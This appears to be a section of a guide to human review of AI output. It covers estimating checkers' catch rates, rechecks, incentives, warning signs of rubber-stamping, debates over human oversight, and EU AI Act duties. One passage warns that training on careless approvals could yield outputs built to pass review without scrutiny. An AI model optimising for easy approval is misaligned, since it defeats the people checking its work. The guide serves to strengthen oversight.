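To measure the catch rate on real errors, a second person can recheck a random sample of the items the checker approved. The second person shouldn't know the checker's verdicts, so the sample should also include some rejected items in their original form. Otherwise, the second person could guess that every item had been approved.

Suppose a checker reviews 1,100 claims and rejects 100, of which 70 turn out to be wrong. A second person rechecks 200 of the 1,000 approved claims and finds 6 errors, or 3%. That suggests the checker missed about 30 errors and caught 70, out of about 100 in total. Because the sample contained so few errors, the number missed could be from 14 to 64, which puts the catch rate between 52% and 83%.

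The method works well only when the tool is often wrong. Suppose the even-handed checker from the opening example, who catches 80% of errors, checks claims from a tool that is wrong half the time. A recheck of 200 approved claims should find about 40 errors. If the tool is wrong one time in a hundred, the same recheck has a 61% chance of finding none.

The second person will also miss some errors, which makes the first person look better than they are. Giving the second person more time and access to more sources helps. Coney suggests occasionally bringing in outside specialists, who lack the familiarity that makes regular reviewers complacent.

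### Estimating what two checkers both missed

When two people check the same text independently, the overlap between the errors they find can be used to estimate how many they both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch, mark and release some, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose the first checker finds 30 real errors, the second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The first checker found 18 of the second's 24 errors, or 75%. If that is also the first checker's catch rate for the whole text, then 30 errors are 75% of the total, which must be 40. In general,

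estimated total = errors the first found × errors the second found ÷ errors both found

or 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40. Together they found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors, so both missed about 4. Chance alone could put the total as high as about 45.

The estimate assumes that an error one person misses is no harder than usual for the other to find. But both will notice a wildly wrong sum, and both may accept a stale figure that matches the most obvious source. Suppose a text contains 20 easy errors, each of which either checker has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones with a 30% chance. On average each person finds 24 errors, and 18 are on both lists, so together they find 30. The formula gives a total of 32, which implies that they missed 2 errors, when they really missed 10.

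Errors that neither person could find don't affect the calculation. If the first text also contained 20 errors that only a transport economist would recognise, the two lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 40, so it is best to treat that figure as a minimum.

Choosing two people with different knowledge reduces the problem, as does having them search for sources separately. They shouldn't share an AI filter, because it would hide the same errors from both.

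### Who should do the checking

People differ greatly in how well they check AI output, but organisations often give the job to whoever is senior or available. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study in which David Dobolyi's team gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face recognition test. In many facial recognition systems, software suggests a match and a person reviews it before anyone acts. Scores varied widely, and Dobolyi says the average person may be no better than a given model. He recommends measuring people's performance at the task, just as one would measure an AI model's.

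The study didn't test who catches the software's mistakes, though. It found that people with high scores judged faces more like the six algorithms did. That could be because both are usually right, but the best recognisers could also share some of the software's errors. An organisation should therefore choose checkers by how well they tell wrong outputs from right ones, using real examples from its own tool, rather than by a general test of knowledge or skill.

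A good checker may still do the job badly if pay or targets discourage careful work. Suppose that checkers earn £5 per draft, a check takes 10 minutes and a repair takes another 10. In a six-hour day without repairs, a checker finishes 36 drafts and earns £180. If the tool is wrong half the time and the checker repairs every error, they finish 24 drafts and earn £120. Finding and repairing the errors costs the checker £60 a day. With a tool that is wrong one time in a hundred, the loss is about £2.

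Bank staff already recognise this problem. Wolters Kluwer, a firm that sells compliance services, asked 230 American bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safeguards. Automation bias came first with 34%, followed by badly aligned incentives with 27%. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at the firm, thinks the two are connected, because people rewarded for speed will probably defer to the AI.

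Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing volume targets and separating the roles so that nobody who benefits from an approval can give it. A bonus for each error found isn't a good replacement because it rewards false alarms. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their results on projected threats, which is fair only if each screener has seen enough of them.

Checkers also need the authority to reject drafts. If approving a draft takes one click but rejecting it takes a meeting with the manager who wants it published, checkers will approve most drafts. An organisation can count how many rejections a manager later reversed, and look up whether the checker or the manager was right.

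### Signs that checking has become a formality

Tests like these take weeks, so it is useful to watch for warning signs in the meantime. Most of the ones below come from Mitchell and colleagues, and the one about confidence comes from Coney. Each can also have a harmless explanation:

| Sign | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter but the approval rate stays the same | Checkers now know the sources better |
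| Complicated texts take no longer than simple ones | The complicated texts contain few new claims |
| Checkers disagree with the tool less often than before | The tool has improved |
| Nobody asks for more evidence when the stakes are high | The draft already quotes its evidence |
| Checkers are confident but miss planted errors | The planted errors are unusually hard |

Some records give clearer evidence of how much checking took place. If looking up a claim takes two minutes, a checker who approves 50 claims in ten minutes can have looked up at most five of them.

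When a tool is often wrong, a high approval rate can be equally clear evidence of poor checking. Suppose audits show that half of a tool's claims are wrong, yet a checker approves 90 out of every 100. Even if all ten rejections are correct, the checker has caught only 10 of 50 errors, and at least 40 of the 90 approved claims are wrong. If the tool were rarely wrong, the same approval rate would be little evidence of how well the checker was working.

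Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring of this kind is workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. People also adapt to whatever a manager measures. For example, a checker with a minimum review time can leave the page open without reading it. The signs are most useful for deciding whose approved items to recheck first.

### Should a person's approval count as a safeguard?

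Researchers and practitioners largely agree that routine approval is weak protection, but they disagree about what to do instead.

Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use in their decisions. He argues that the evidence doesn't support the policies' assumption that people can do this job. Worse, a requirement for human oversight can make a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to adopt. When the algorithm causes harm, the vendor and the agency can blame the person who approved the decision. Green also doubts that better training or design will solve the problem.

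Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review this case through a democratic process, and the agency couldn't adopt the algorithm without approval. In Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he also says that the people who review automated bans on Gmail accounts have many cases and a tight schedule.

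Green's demand for evidence is reasonable for any organisation, and planted errors and blind rechecks could supply it. His proposal for a public vote on every tool concerns government decisions about people, where the person affected usually can't go elsewhere. A vote would be excessive for a tool used on a council officer's background paragraph.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that oversight often fails but want to support the people who do it. They think developers should build in pauses for thought, such as asking "what evidence would change your mind?" before an important approval, and should group related actions for people to review together. They say employers should provide breaks, rotation, training and practice without AI. They argue that no single measure is enough, and that breaks, audits and planted errors work even when the checker's judgement has slipped.

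Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. The researchers reply that a search engine returns documents for someone to assess, while an agent takes a series of actions that someone has to follow and authorise as they happen. Another objection is that clearer explanations and logs will be enough. The researchers agree that both help, but say that people seldom read every detail and that an explanation can itself be wrong or persuade someone to accept a mistake.

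They also describe a possible vicious circle. Developers often use people's approvals to train AI systems, so if tired checkers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could produce outputs that are even easier to approve without thinking.

The claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" is the weak point of their case. The studies of coders and doctors described earlier give some reason to expect less careful checking, but much weaker evidence of a lasting loss of skill. Nobody has tested their measures together, and one of them, judging first, didn't help in the heart-sound experiment. Their list is a good source of things to try if the organisation measures the catch rate before and after.

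Some practitioners would stop asking people for routine approvals. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports that Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, compares approving an agent's actions to working in an emergency room full of beeping machines. New staff run to every alarm, but after enough false ones they stop responding, and eventually a patient comes to harm.

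Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each of Amazon's agents has its own identity, so the log records that an agent acted for a named employee, who remains responsible for the result. Narrow permissions and automatic limits replace a person at the end of the process. Hembree points out that Amazon sells AI agents and customers can run far more of them if nobody has to approve each step. That commercial interest doesn't make Brandwine wrong about how people respond to repeated alarms.

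His approach works better for controlling actions than for checking facts. Software can stop an agent from deleting a database, but permission settings can't reveal that a bus contract now costs £390,000. A log can show who is responsible for a false statement, but only after someone has found the error. If the tool is wrong half the time, making someone responsible for its claims without checking them would leave half of them wrong. If it is wrong one time in a hundred and errors are easy to correct, a responsible owner and regular audits may well be better than having a person approve everything.

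The main disagreement is about what to do when nobody knows whether the checkers are any good. Green would hold the tool back, Mitchell and colleagues would improve the checkers' conditions, and Brandwine would rely on other controls. Green has the strongest case where mistakes do serious harm, because there is no reason to think that untested checkers will catch them.

### What Article 14 requires

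The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the EU AI Act's rule on overseeing high-risk systems. The rule requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

The people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

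- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely.

The organisation that uses the system also has duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

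These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed them because the technical standards and national arrangements weren't ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies them from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product safety laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way.

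Most everyday factual writing isn't a high-risk use, so Article 14 wouldn't have covered CNET's explainers. Where it does apply, it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A provider could warn overseers about automation bias and give them a working override button, but the overseers might still miss two thirds of the errors. It is unclear from the text whether that would count as effective oversight.

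The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, except in some policing, migration, border and asylum cases where this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. If both people judge every match without seeing each other's verdict, their results will also provide the figures for the two-checker estimate.
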